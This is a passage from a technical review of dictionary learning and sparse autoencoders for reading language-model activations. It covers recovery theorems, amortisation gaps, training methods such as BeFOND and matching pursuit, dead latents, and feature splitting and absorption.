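The theorem also fails in a simple case where every signal is a sum or difference of two true atoms, so k = 2 and the weights are 1 or −1. Suppose the learned atoms are the scaled sum and difference of every pair of true atoms, which makes 4,830 learned atoms if there are 70 true ones. Every signal is then a multiple of one learned atom, so E₁ is zero, and ζ is also zero. With enough signals, the theorem would force the distance to zero, but none of the learned atoms is a true one, and the distance is about 0.59 if the true atoms are nearly perpendicular. The proof wrongly averages over the signs of the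 weights as though the choice of the best learned atom didn't depend on them. This error doesn't affect the experimental results, because the experiments don't rely on the theorem.

Atoms that combine true atoms become a more serious problem when the signals are noisy. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a dictionary with enough extra atoms can then have a lower expected error than the true dictionary, even though it does not contain the true atoms. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect search for the best k-atom code, so more signals or a better solver would not remove the problem.

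Their construction fills the learned dictionary with a fine grid of combinations of two true atoms. A code that uses k of these combinations can approximate one that uses 2k true atoms. The signal uses only k true atoms, so the other k can fit noise. Each fits the noise in roughly one dimension, which lowers the squared error by about σ², the variance of the noise in each entry. The advantage over the true dictionary is therefore of order kσ², however strong the signal is.

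For m true atoms in n dimensions, the construction needs on the order of m²n atoms when the weights are bounded. With 200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, that is about four million if the constant is 1. The theorem also doesn't establish that a learner with a modest surplus of atoms will learn such a dictionary.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose to prevent this by hiding part of each signal. Their algorithm computes the code from some entries and updates the dictionary using only the error on the others. If the noise is independent across entries, fitting the noise in the visible entries doesn't help predict the hidden ones. They prove that the true dictionary's error under this objective approaches the lowest possible error as the signal grows stronger relative to the noise, provided the visible parts of the atoms have low coherence.

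The experiments compared the standard and masked objectives on 1,000 signals in 100 dimensions, each built from five of 200 true atoms. The learned dictionaries had between 200 and 1,000 atoms. The masked objective computed codes from 90 entries of each signal and hid the other 10. When the noise was about as strong as the signal, both objectives came closest to the true atoms with around 400 learned atoms. The standard objective did much worse with larger dictionaries, while the masked objective was much less sensitive to size.

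The peak at 400 is weaker evidence for surplus atoms than it appears, because each atom was initialized with an extra signal, so a larger dictionary also began with more data. With the standard objective, training on noisy data left the 400 atoms further from the truth than they had been at the start. A fivefold surplus is not harmful in itself, since both versions recovered the true atoms almost perfectly with 1,000 learned atoms when the noise had only about 1% of the signal's energy.

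Not all noise has this effect. In one noisy-OR experiment, Buhai and colleagues flipped every fourth pixel with a probability of 10%. Learning 9 causes instead of 8 raised the average number of true causes found from 4.4 to 5.6, and in successful runs the extra cause tended to represent the pattern of flipped pixels. Surplus atoms can represent noise that has a fixed pattern, which independent noise lacks.

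### When the truth itself is overcomplete

All these experiments kept the true dictionary fixed and varied the learner. Whether a more overcomplete true dictionary makes the search harder is a separate question about the objective's landscape (its peaks, valleys and flat regions).

Reordering 70 atoms or changing their signs gives about 10¹²¹ equally good versions of one dictionary, and averages of these versions are usually bad, so no objective that treats them alike can be convex in the atoms. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, explain why such problems can still be tractable. In the favourable cases, the only local minima are equivalent versions of the true solution. Saddle points lie between them, where the slope is zero but the objective still curves downwards in some direction, so an algorithm can escape. Zhang and colleagues caution that proofs exist only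 for particular problems under restrictive assumptions.

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, prove it for a search that looks for one atom at a time. Among all vectors q of length one, the search maximises

(⟨q, x₁⟩⁴ + … + ⟨q, x_N⟩⁴) / N.

They assume that each weight in a code is nonzero with probability θ and then follows a Gaussian distribution with variance one, and that the true dictionary is a tight frame. With many signals, the average then approaches

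3θ(1 − θ)(⟨q, d₁⟩⁴ + … + ⟨q, d_m⟩⁴) + 3θ²(m/n)².

Only the first part depends on q. Apart from a constant factor, it is ‖Dᵀq‖₄⁴, the sum of the fourth powers of the overlaps between q and the atoms. In a tight frame, the squares of these overlaps always add up to m/n. With the sum of squares fixed, the sum of fourth powers is large when one overlap is much larger than the rest, which happens when q is an atom and the other atoms barely overlap it.

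For two perpendicular atoms in the plane, the sum of the fourth powers of their inner products with a unit vector q is 1 when q is an atom and 0.5 when q is halfway between them, so maximizing the sum leads to an atom. But for three atoms at 120 degrees, the sum is 1.125 in every direction, so maximizing it can't locate the atoms. These three atoms also form a tight frame, but their coherence is 0.5, so low coherence is essential.

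The theorem requires a coherence below 1/40 and an overcompleteness ratio m/n below about 3. Under these conditions, and with enough signals, every local maximum is close to a true atom or its negative, with an inner product of at least about 0.99. At every other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads uphill. Methods that can escape such points therefore find an atom from a random start.

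The limit of 3 applies only as the coherence approaches zero. By the theorem's formula, a ratio of 2 requires a coherence below about 0.000004, which is possible only in more than 30 billion dimensions because of the Welch bound. In simulations that assumed unlimited data, however, Qu and colleagues found that the search worked until m reached roughly n², which is 4,096 atoms for n = 64. They believe the gap between the theorem and the simulations comes from loose steps in the proof. They also suspect that there are no bad local maxima in this larger range either, but they do not prove this.

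In the simulations, recovering a more overcomplete true dictionary took more signals. Each run finds only one atom, and which one depends on the starting point. Finding all m atoms took about m log m runs, or about 1,000 for 192 atoms. The theorem assumes signals without noise and doesn't apply to K-SVD or the other methods that adjust all the atoms and codes together.

### Dictionaries of unlimited size

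Some surplus atoms make learning easier, and an unlimited surplus in one sense removes the local minima. In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) turn dictionary learning into a convex problem by removing the limit on the number of atoms.

Dictionary learning can be made convex by optimising the reconstructed signals R = DZ directly, instead of the dictionary D and the codes Z separately. The penalty on R is the smallest total penalty of any dictionary and codes that produce it. This penalty is convex because any two reconstructions, each with its own dictionary and codes, can be averaged by placing the dictionaries side by side and halving all the codes, which gives the average of the two penalties. The combined dictionary has twice as many atoms, so the argument fails if dictionary size is limited.

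In the earlier example, where the signal is 1, averaging the two solutions gave an atom and a weight that were both zero. But both solutions reconstruct the signal as 1, so averaging their reconstructions still gives 1.

Bach and colleagues list three caveats. Computing the penalty may take exponential time, the best dictionary may need an unbounded number of atoms, and an algorithm that adjusts the atoms and codes directly can still end in a local minimum, even with very many atoms. In their simulations, the convex approach did worse than ordinary dictionary learning when the codes were very sparse and the dictionary small, though it did better in other cases.

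*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a finite dictionary size that is large enough when all weights are non-negative. A formula gives the best dictionary, D, for any set of codes, Z, so D can be eliminated from the objective. What remains is a convex function of Q = ZᵀZ alone, the matrix of inner products between the codes of every pair of signals.

A table is called completely positive if it equals AᵀA for some matrix A without negative entries. These tables form a convex set if A may have any number of rows. Each row corresponds to one atom, so limiting the size of the dictionary limits the number of rows. A known theorem shows that A never needs more than N(N + 1)/2 rows for N signals, so with that many atoms the limit has no effect and the whole problem is convex. This takes 45,150 atoms for 300 signals and about 500 billion for a million signals.

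Even with so many atoms, the problem isn't easy to solve. A convex problem has no misleading local minima, but a solver must still keep its solution inside the permitted set, and deciding whether a table is completely positive is NP-hard. Dorrell therefore considers the result more useful for theory than for practice.

The solution is also disappointing because, with an L1 penalty and no limit on the dictionary's size, an optimal dictionary has one atom for each data point. The L1 norm of a code can't be smaller than the length of the signal it reconstructs, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. A single atom that points along the signal achieves this minimum, as (0.6, 0.8) did for the signal (1.2, 1.6).

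A dictionary that stores each training signal as its own atom can fit every training signal perfectly as the penalty approaches zero, with only one nonzero weight in each code. But each code then identifies only the signal it came from, not the parts that different signals share, which dictionary learning is meant to find.

Bach and colleagues trace this to the L1 norm, under which sharing an atom doesn't lower the penalty. If two signals each use the same atom with a weight of 1, the total penalty is 2, the same as when each has its own atom. With the L2 norm of each atom's weights across signals, sharing lowers the penalty to 1.41. Used alone, the L2 norm gives a small dictionary but codes that aren't sparse, so they combine the two norms. They know of no efficient algorithm for the exact combined problem and solve an approximation.

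Under the L1 penalty, a perfect solution doesn't always need as many atoms as data points, because signals that point in the same direction can share one. Dorrell's version also adds a fixed bias vector b to every reconstruction, so the number of atoms needed depends on how many rays starting at b it takes to pass through all the data. As the penalty approaches zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. For points arranged in a cross in the plane, b lies at the centre and four rays cover all the points. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on such data, only four became active. Points within distance λ of b, where λ is the strength of the penalty, need no atom.

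There is also a simple test of whether more atoms could help. For a signal with residual e, adding an atom that points along e with a small weight w lowers half the squared error by about w‖e‖₂ and raises the penalty by λw, so it reduces the total loss only if the residual is longer than λ. Dorrell proves that if a dictionary and its codes are locally optimal and no residual is longer than λ, they are optimal among dictionaries of every size.

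The true dictionary usually fails this test. Suppose its atoms are perpendicular, there is no bias, and a signal contains k of them. The L1 penalty makes each of the k weights too small by λ, so the residual has length λ√k. For k = 3 this is 1.73λ, so adding an atom that combines the three true atoms would lower the objective. The true dictionary passes only when every signal contains a single atom, in which case the rays in the data are the true atoms.

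## Sparse autoencoders as fast sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary for the activations of another neural network. Its objective is close to Olshausen and Field's, but it predicts each code in a single pass instead of optimizing it iteratively. Speed matters because a language model produces a new activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Some SAEs train on billions of tokens, and a solver such as FISTA would take a hundred steps or more for each one.

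### Superposition

Researchers need a dictionary to read a layer's activations because they keep finding single units that respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer encodes many more features (m) than it has dimensions (n), so each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit. No more than n directions can all be perpendicular, but a high-dimensional space has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and their overlaps cause little interference when few features are active at once.

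Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write this assumption as x ≈ Dz, where the dictionary D has far more atoms than dimensions and a coherence below a small limit, and each code z has at most k nonzero weights. Theorems about unique sparse codes start from similar conditions. Reading an activation then requires sparse inference, and also dictionary learning, because nobody knows a language model's atoms in advance.

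Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that units can respond to several concepts even when features don't outnumber units. They add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so its successes don't prove the hypothesis. Some concepts also don't seem to correspond to single directions, and a dictionary of single atoms describes those poorly.

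### One activation from encoder to decoder

In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Two papers from 2023 established SAEs as the usual tool: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues. Both studied small models and found that the learned features were more likely than single units to stand for one concept.

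An SAE consists of two equations:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder first subtracts b, a fixed vector that the decoder adds back at the end. Each row of W then takes one projection of what remains, c adds a constant to each projection, and σ decides which latents stay active. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to get x̂, the reconstruction. In the original version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

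‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

over W, D, b and c together, with every atom at length one.

As an example of these steps, take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of W be the atoms, let b be zero, and let the activation be (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third atom. The projections are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The second latent is zero only if its constant is −1.6 or lower, so let every entry of c be −1.7. Adding c gives −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, and ReLU then gives the code (0, 0, 0.3). The decoder returns (0.18, 0.24). The SAE picks the right atom, but its output has only 15% of the activation's length.

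Training could restore the missing weight by making the third row of W longer, but the L1 penalty works against a full recovery. With only the third atom active, the loss is (2 − z₃)² + λz₃, which is smallest at z₃ = 2 − λ/2. ISTA's penalty causes the same shrinkage, and much of the later work on SAEs tries to remove it by choosing the active latents differently.

| Rule | Latents that stay active | Code in the example | Setting to choose |
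|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Those above zero after adding c | (0, 0, 0.3) | Penalty λ |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own learned threshold (here 1.7) | (0, 0, 2) | Penalty λ and details of training |
| TopK | The k largest (here k = 1) | (0, 0, 2) | k |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, k per activation on average | Depends on the batch | Average k |

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK all leave the surviving weights at full size, but they distribute the active latents across activations differently. Suppose k is 2, and one activation has projections of 3, 2.5 and 2 while another has 2.2, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest from each, so it keeps the 0.3 and drops the 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first activation gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, like JumpReLU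 with a shared threshold, so that an activation's code no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

JumpReLU is harder to train. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing but occasionally switches a latent on or off, so the slope that training would normally follow is zero almost everywhere. Training instead uses an artificial slope near the threshold. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has given the strongest reconstructions at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, while TopK eliminates λ. They warn that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably make the latents more useful.

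Tests with known features support that warning. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built artificial activations from chosen atoms and trained five kinds of SAE on them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed almost identically. A Matryoshka SAE detected the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. This type is trained on the sum of several reconstruction losses, each using a different number of latents from the start of the list, which pushes common, general concepts towards the front.

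### The amortisation gap

Training one encoder for all signals is called amortised inference because it replaces a separate search for each signal. The encoder may return a worse code than the search would have found, and the difference is called the amortisation gap.

The three atoms show where such a gap can come from. Suppose every weight is 0 or 1, and the possible activations are zero, the first atom, the second atom, the sum of those two, and the third atom alone. Each of these five has only one code, so a search would always find it. An encoder has to switch the third latent on for (0.6, 0.8) and leave it off for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These last four points are the corners of a square that contains (0.6, 0.8), so whatever the row of W, at least one corner has a projection onto it at least as large as the third atom's. Any threshold low enough to switch the latent on for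 the third atom therefore also switches it on for that corner.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder made of one linear step and a nonlinear function must have an amortisation gap, even where the codes can be recovered according to compressed sensing theory.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to probabilities. In its model, each atom is present or absent independently of the others, and the activation is the sum of the atoms present plus Gaussian noise. An ideal latent would give the probability that its atom is present, given the activation. According to Proposition 4.1, if at least one other atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that atom, no function of a single projection equals this probability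 for every activation. This holds for functions of any shape, so replacing the threshold with a more elaborate function doesn't help.

For two atoms and noise of variance one, the proof follows the log-odds that the first atom is present, which is another way to express its probability. They rise fastest in the direction

d₁ − s(x)d₂,

where s(x) is how much the probability of the second atom would fall if the first were known to be present. When the activation leaves no doubt about the second atom, s(x) is close to zero. When the second atom is uncertain, s(x) is larger, provided the atoms overlap positively. The direction therefore turns as the activation changes. But a function of one projection can vary only along one fixed direction.

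Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a lawn and a roof. Rain adds 2 units of wetness to the lawn and 3 to the roof, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05 units. The lawn's measured wetness is 2 in both cases below. The roof's is 1.5, halfway between dry and wet, in the first case and 3 in the second.

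| Method | Ambiguous roof: rain | Ambiguous roof: sprinkler | Wet roof: rain | Wet roof: sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 29.2% | 29.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% |
| Best single-projection encoder | 21.8% | 13.9% | 95.8% | 6.4% |
| Iterative inference | 22.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 2.0% |

The wet roof makes rain almost certain, and rain explains away the wet lawn, so the sprinkler becomes unlikely. The encoder can only approximate this, because its sprinkler projection subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of roof wetness, about a third of what it adds for each unit of lawn wetness. In the exact calculation, the amount subtracted depends on how uncertain the rain is, so the encoder gives the sprinkler less than half its true probability when the roof is ambiguous. The iterative method is also inexact, because it treats the two causes as independent once the readings are known, but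 its average divergence from the exact answer is less than half the encoder's.

The proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent stays active depends on all the other projections. But this competition isn't the same as explaining away. If the rows of W are the three atoms, the activation (1, 1) has projections of 1, 1 and 1.4, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the third latent even when the activation is the sum of the first two atoms.

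The proposition also doesn't give the size of the error. Vafaii and colleagues prove that their iterative method, run for long enough, has a lower average error than any single-projection encoder. For atoms of equal length, the proof requires that length to be less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. With longer atoms, the iterative method can have several local minima, one for each competing explanation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

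### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

When an SAE fails to recover the true features, its encoder may be assigning the wrong weights to correct atoms, or the atoms may be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguished these causes using artificial activations with a known dictionary. They mixed between 50 and 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions, with only k concepts active at a time. They then tested how well the methods recovered the concepts' weights and predicted whether the first concept's weight was above 0.5.

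The researchers made the prediction harder by changing which concepts occurred together. During training, the first concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the test it appeared with concepts from the other half. An encoder or probe that had learned to recognise the first concept partly from the concepts it appeared with in training would fail.

At every size, FISTA with the true dictionary recovered weights that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true weights on familiar combinations, and predictions on the new combinations were about 97% accurate. The activations therefore contained the information, and a known method could extract it.

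Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery. Many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially different directions from the true ones, and no inference method can compensate for that. They concluded that dictionary learning, not inference, limits SAEs.

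This experiment changes the encoder only after training, so it does not test whether better codes during training would have led to better atoms. Errors in the codes can make the atoms less accurate as they are learned. The same study also trained dictionaries with FISTA codes from the start, which gives a partial answer. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, this raised the correlation with the true weights from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once there were 1,000 training signals. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. With up to 500 concepts, the FISTA-trained dictionaries also beat linear probes on new combinations, 92% to 83%.

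FISTA's advantage over SAEs disappeared with larger dictionaries. With 5,000 concepts, the atoms learned with FISTA had an average overlap of about 0.25 with the true ones, and recovery was about as poor as for SAEs. Accurate inference during training was therefore enough to learn small dictionaries but not large ones.

This test can't be run on a real language model because nobody knows the model's true atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text-sorting tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the FISTA-trained dictionary, 94.6% with a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. The dictionary's gain over the SAE was consistent but small, and these tasks don't involve new combinations of concepts.

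The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives a separate reason to look beyond the encoder. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, and about 34 are active at a time. Features vary in how often they occur, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present. On average, a feature's closest neighbour overlaps it by about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be about as crowded if it held a billion features.

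The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. It combines missed detections and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with the true answers as labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe compares one projection of the activation with a threshold, just as a JumpReLU latent does. So on this data a single projection can detect common features nearly perfectly, and most of the SAEs' shortfall must come from how they learn without labels. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which favors latents that blend several features.

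### When stronger inference fits the noise

A matching-pursuit SAE improves the search for each code by replacing the encoder with k steps of matching pursuit. Each step chooses an atom based on what the earlier atoms left unexplained, which a standard encoder can't do. Training adjusts the dictionary through all k steps.

On the benchmark, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type but were poor at recovering the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the same 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even though their atoms moved further from the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the more flexible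 search, which uses chance overlaps between features to find combinations of atoms that fit the activations without learning the features that produced them.

Chidambaram and colleagues showed that dictionaries with too many atoms can go wrong in a similar way by fitting noise, but here the learned dictionary has fewer atoms than the true one. In both cases, the training error falls while the atoms get worse, so we can't detect the problem from the training error.

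A later comparison gives less clear evidence against matching pursuit. Vafaii and colleagues ran a modified version of the same benchmark, again with 4,096 latents, and measured the average overlap between each learned atom and its matched true atom. The table includes their own method, BeFOND.

| Method | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
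| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With 768 dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs did slightly worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in line with the earlier finding. But with 256 dimensions they scored 0.68, while JumpReLU fell to 0.56 and BatchTopK to 0.49. In this version, the matching-pursuit SAEs' recovery still declines as features overlap more, but much less than that of the other two. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty declined just as little, from 0.60 with 1,536 dimensions to 0.58 with 256, but scored lower than matching pursuit throughout. The two studies used different target sparsities and somewhat different data, and neither explains the discrepancy. In an earlier test by Chanin on real Gemma-2-2B activations, matching-pursuit SAEs also reconstructed better than standard SAEs but did worse when single latents were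 used to detect concepts.

### Changing inference and learning together

BeFOND replaces both the encoder and the usual way of training the atoms. Each latent is either on or off, and inference estimates the probability that it is on. This estimate starts from how common the latent is. The method then repeatedly raises the probabilities of atoms that resemble the activation and lowers those of atoms whose contribution is already explained by other active atoms. It also steadily pulls the probabilities back towards their starting values, so a latent stays on only if there is real evidence for it.

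The change to learning concerns rare features. In Olshausen and Field's rule, signals that don't use an atom contribute nothing to its average update. In the benchmark, the rarest atom appears in one signal out of 2,000 and the most common in 40% of them, so the rarest moves about 800 times more slowly for the same error. The Adam optimiser, which most SAEs use, rescales each step by the typical size of recent ones. In a simplified analysis, Vafaii and colleagues find that Adam still leaves a slowdown of at least the square root of that ratio, here about 28.

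BeFOND divides out the frequency, so rare and common atoms approach their best positions at the same rate if its frequency estimates are right. The method of optimal directions makes a similar correction by multiplying by (ZZᵀ)⁻¹. BeFOND in effect moves the dictionary part of the way towards the one this older method would compute for the batch, after allowing for uncertainty in the codes.

Tests that removed one change at a time suggest that both matter. With 256 dimensions, the average overlap with the true atoms was 0.28 when latents couldn't influence one another and 0.69 when active latents could suppress overlapping ones. In another test, with one latent for each of the 16,384 features, the full method reached an overlap of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Versions that learned their atoms by ordinary gradient steps, including one that kept BeFOND's inference, were still below 0.50 after 100,000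 updates. Each version was tuned separately, so these results compare complete training recipes rather than single changes.

Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 16,384 and 524,288 atoms on Gemma-2-2B activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, so the largest dictionary has about 228 atoms per dimension. One of their measures, RAVEL, tests whether changing a few latents can alter one attribute of something the model represents, such as a city's country, without disturbing its other attributes. At the largest size, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND was better both at making the intended change and at leaving the other attributes unchanged.

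A second measure is how accurately a single latent can sort texts, averaged over 113 tasks. At the largest dictionary size, BeFOND scored 78.9% and the best standard SAE scored 77.4%. The advantage shrank when a classifier could combine five latents. BeFOND also gained more from extra atoms. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, its RAVEL score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 and its single-latent accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while the standard SAEs gained only about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

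The same experiment included another iterative method, which trained its atoms with Adam. At the largest size, it scored 0.685 on RAVEL, well below BatchTopK, so iterative inference alone did not produce BeFOND's gains. Likewise, FISTA did not fix an SAE's poor dictionary, and matching-pursuit SAEs learned to reconstruct activations without learning their features. Closing the amortisation gap helps only if the better codes also lead to better atoms. The results with large dictionaries suggest that rare features are one reason they often don't, since atoms that are almost never active receive little training signal, however good the codes are. So far, the evidence that BeFOND solves this on a real model comes from one layer of one language model.

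BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. For the largest dictionary, training on a million tokens took 989 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At these rates, the full 50 million tokens would take nearly 14 hours instead of about one. Encoding activations with the trained dictionary is also slower, because BeFOND used ten inference steps, while a standard SAE needs one pass.

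Vafaii and colleagues weigh this against a large reduction in training data. BeFOND needed only about 6 million tokens to match the single-latent accuracy of the released Gemma Scope SAEs, which had trained on 8 billion. But a Matryoshka SAE in the same study also matched that accuracy with 50 million tokens, so a large part of the thousandfold reduction doesn't depend on BeFOND.

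## What changes as a sparse autoencoder grows wider

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, m. A wide SAE could copy a narrower one and leave the extra latents unused, so the lowest loss it can reach is never higher than the narrower one's. In practice, wider SAEs usually reconstruct activations better. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the scaling studies of 2024 found this, but also that wider SAEs often do worse on practical tasks.

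### More latents, and more that never fire

In 2024, it was still news that SAEs worked on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, only eight months after the first results. Several groups have since released SAEs for every layer of an open model.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases SAEs trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The millions in the title must be a total across SAEs, because no single SAE has more than about 65,000 latents. The smallest model has 28 layers with three SAE positions in each, which makes about 5.5 million latents at that width. Different layers probably share many concepts, so the number of distinct features is smaller. The paper leaves broad tests of interpretability to future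 work.

One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, keeping the number of active latents the same. On the outputs of attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less reliably. In one early layer, the wider SAE also reconstructed the activations unusually poorly. In principle, a wider SAE can always match a narrower one, so training must have failed to find the better solution there.

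One common failure is a dead latent, which never activates and so gets no ordinary training signal. Many SAEs therefore add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tripled the width of an SAE on a late layer of Qwen3-8B, from about 16,000 latents to 49,000. With 50 million training tokens, this raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew only from about 3,700 to 5,200. But an SAE with 65,536 latents on a middle layer had no dead latents after 500 million tokens, so width alone doesn't determine how many die.

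The share of dead latents also depends on the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. It traces the difference to outliers in the activations, whose effect is visible before training starts. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), adding latents did not measurably change the error of the sparsest SAEs, possibly because many latents stayed dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in L1 SAEs on their synthetic benchmark as long as they raised the penalty gradually at the start of training.

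Even live latents can be wasted. An encoder's projection depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction, so long activations turn on latents that match them poorly. Naihin and Stambler point out that the model itself normalises away most of this length before the next step of its computation. They replaced the projection with

‖x‖₂ᵃ · cos(x, w),

where x is measured from the decoder's bias, w is a latent's encoder direction and training chooses a. An ordinary projection corresponds to a = 1, but training settled at about 0.26. With the same width and equally good reconstruction, the accuracy of the best single latent on eight text-sorting datasets rose from 66.7% to 80.8%. The ordinary encoder was better on sentiment, where length may carry useful information.

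Extra width also makes room for rarer features, but learning them takes more data. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about 50 times in 50 million.

### Splitting and absorption

Many of the extra latents in a wider SAE divide up a concept that a narrower SAE represents with one latent. This is called feature splitting. The standard example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a 2023 experiment on a one-layer language model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded to digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encoded ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

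These divisions can reflect real differences in the model's behaviour. In base64, two digits in a row usually form a single token, so the model predicts something other than a digit after a digit token. A separate latent for digits captures this. But someone who wants to detect base64 in general has to find and combine several latents.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

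The "short" latent's atom had about a fifth as much overlap with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's atom. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on this token as the main latent usually is, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the first-letter information, although a researcher would be unlikely to look for it there.

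"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts a case only when the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly has the largest effect, so it probably misses many cases.

In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues saw a general latent stop responding to a specific name as width increased. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

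### Why a combination gets its own atom

The sparsity penalty rewards both changes. Suppose an activation contains one unit of each of two perpendicular atoms of length one. Using both atoms gives an L1 norm of 2. Their sum has length 1.41, so a single atom of length one pointing in that direction reproduces the activation exactly with a weight of 1.41. This lowers the L1 norm by 0.59 and uses one latent instead of two.

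When a specific feature occurs only together with a general one, the SAE can represent both with one active latent instead of two, without adding an extra latent. Suppose the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The specific latent's atom can then point along the sum of the two features, while the general latent switches off on that 5% of inputs.

| Input | Share of inputs | L1, one atom per feature | L1, with absorption |
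|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both features | 5% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

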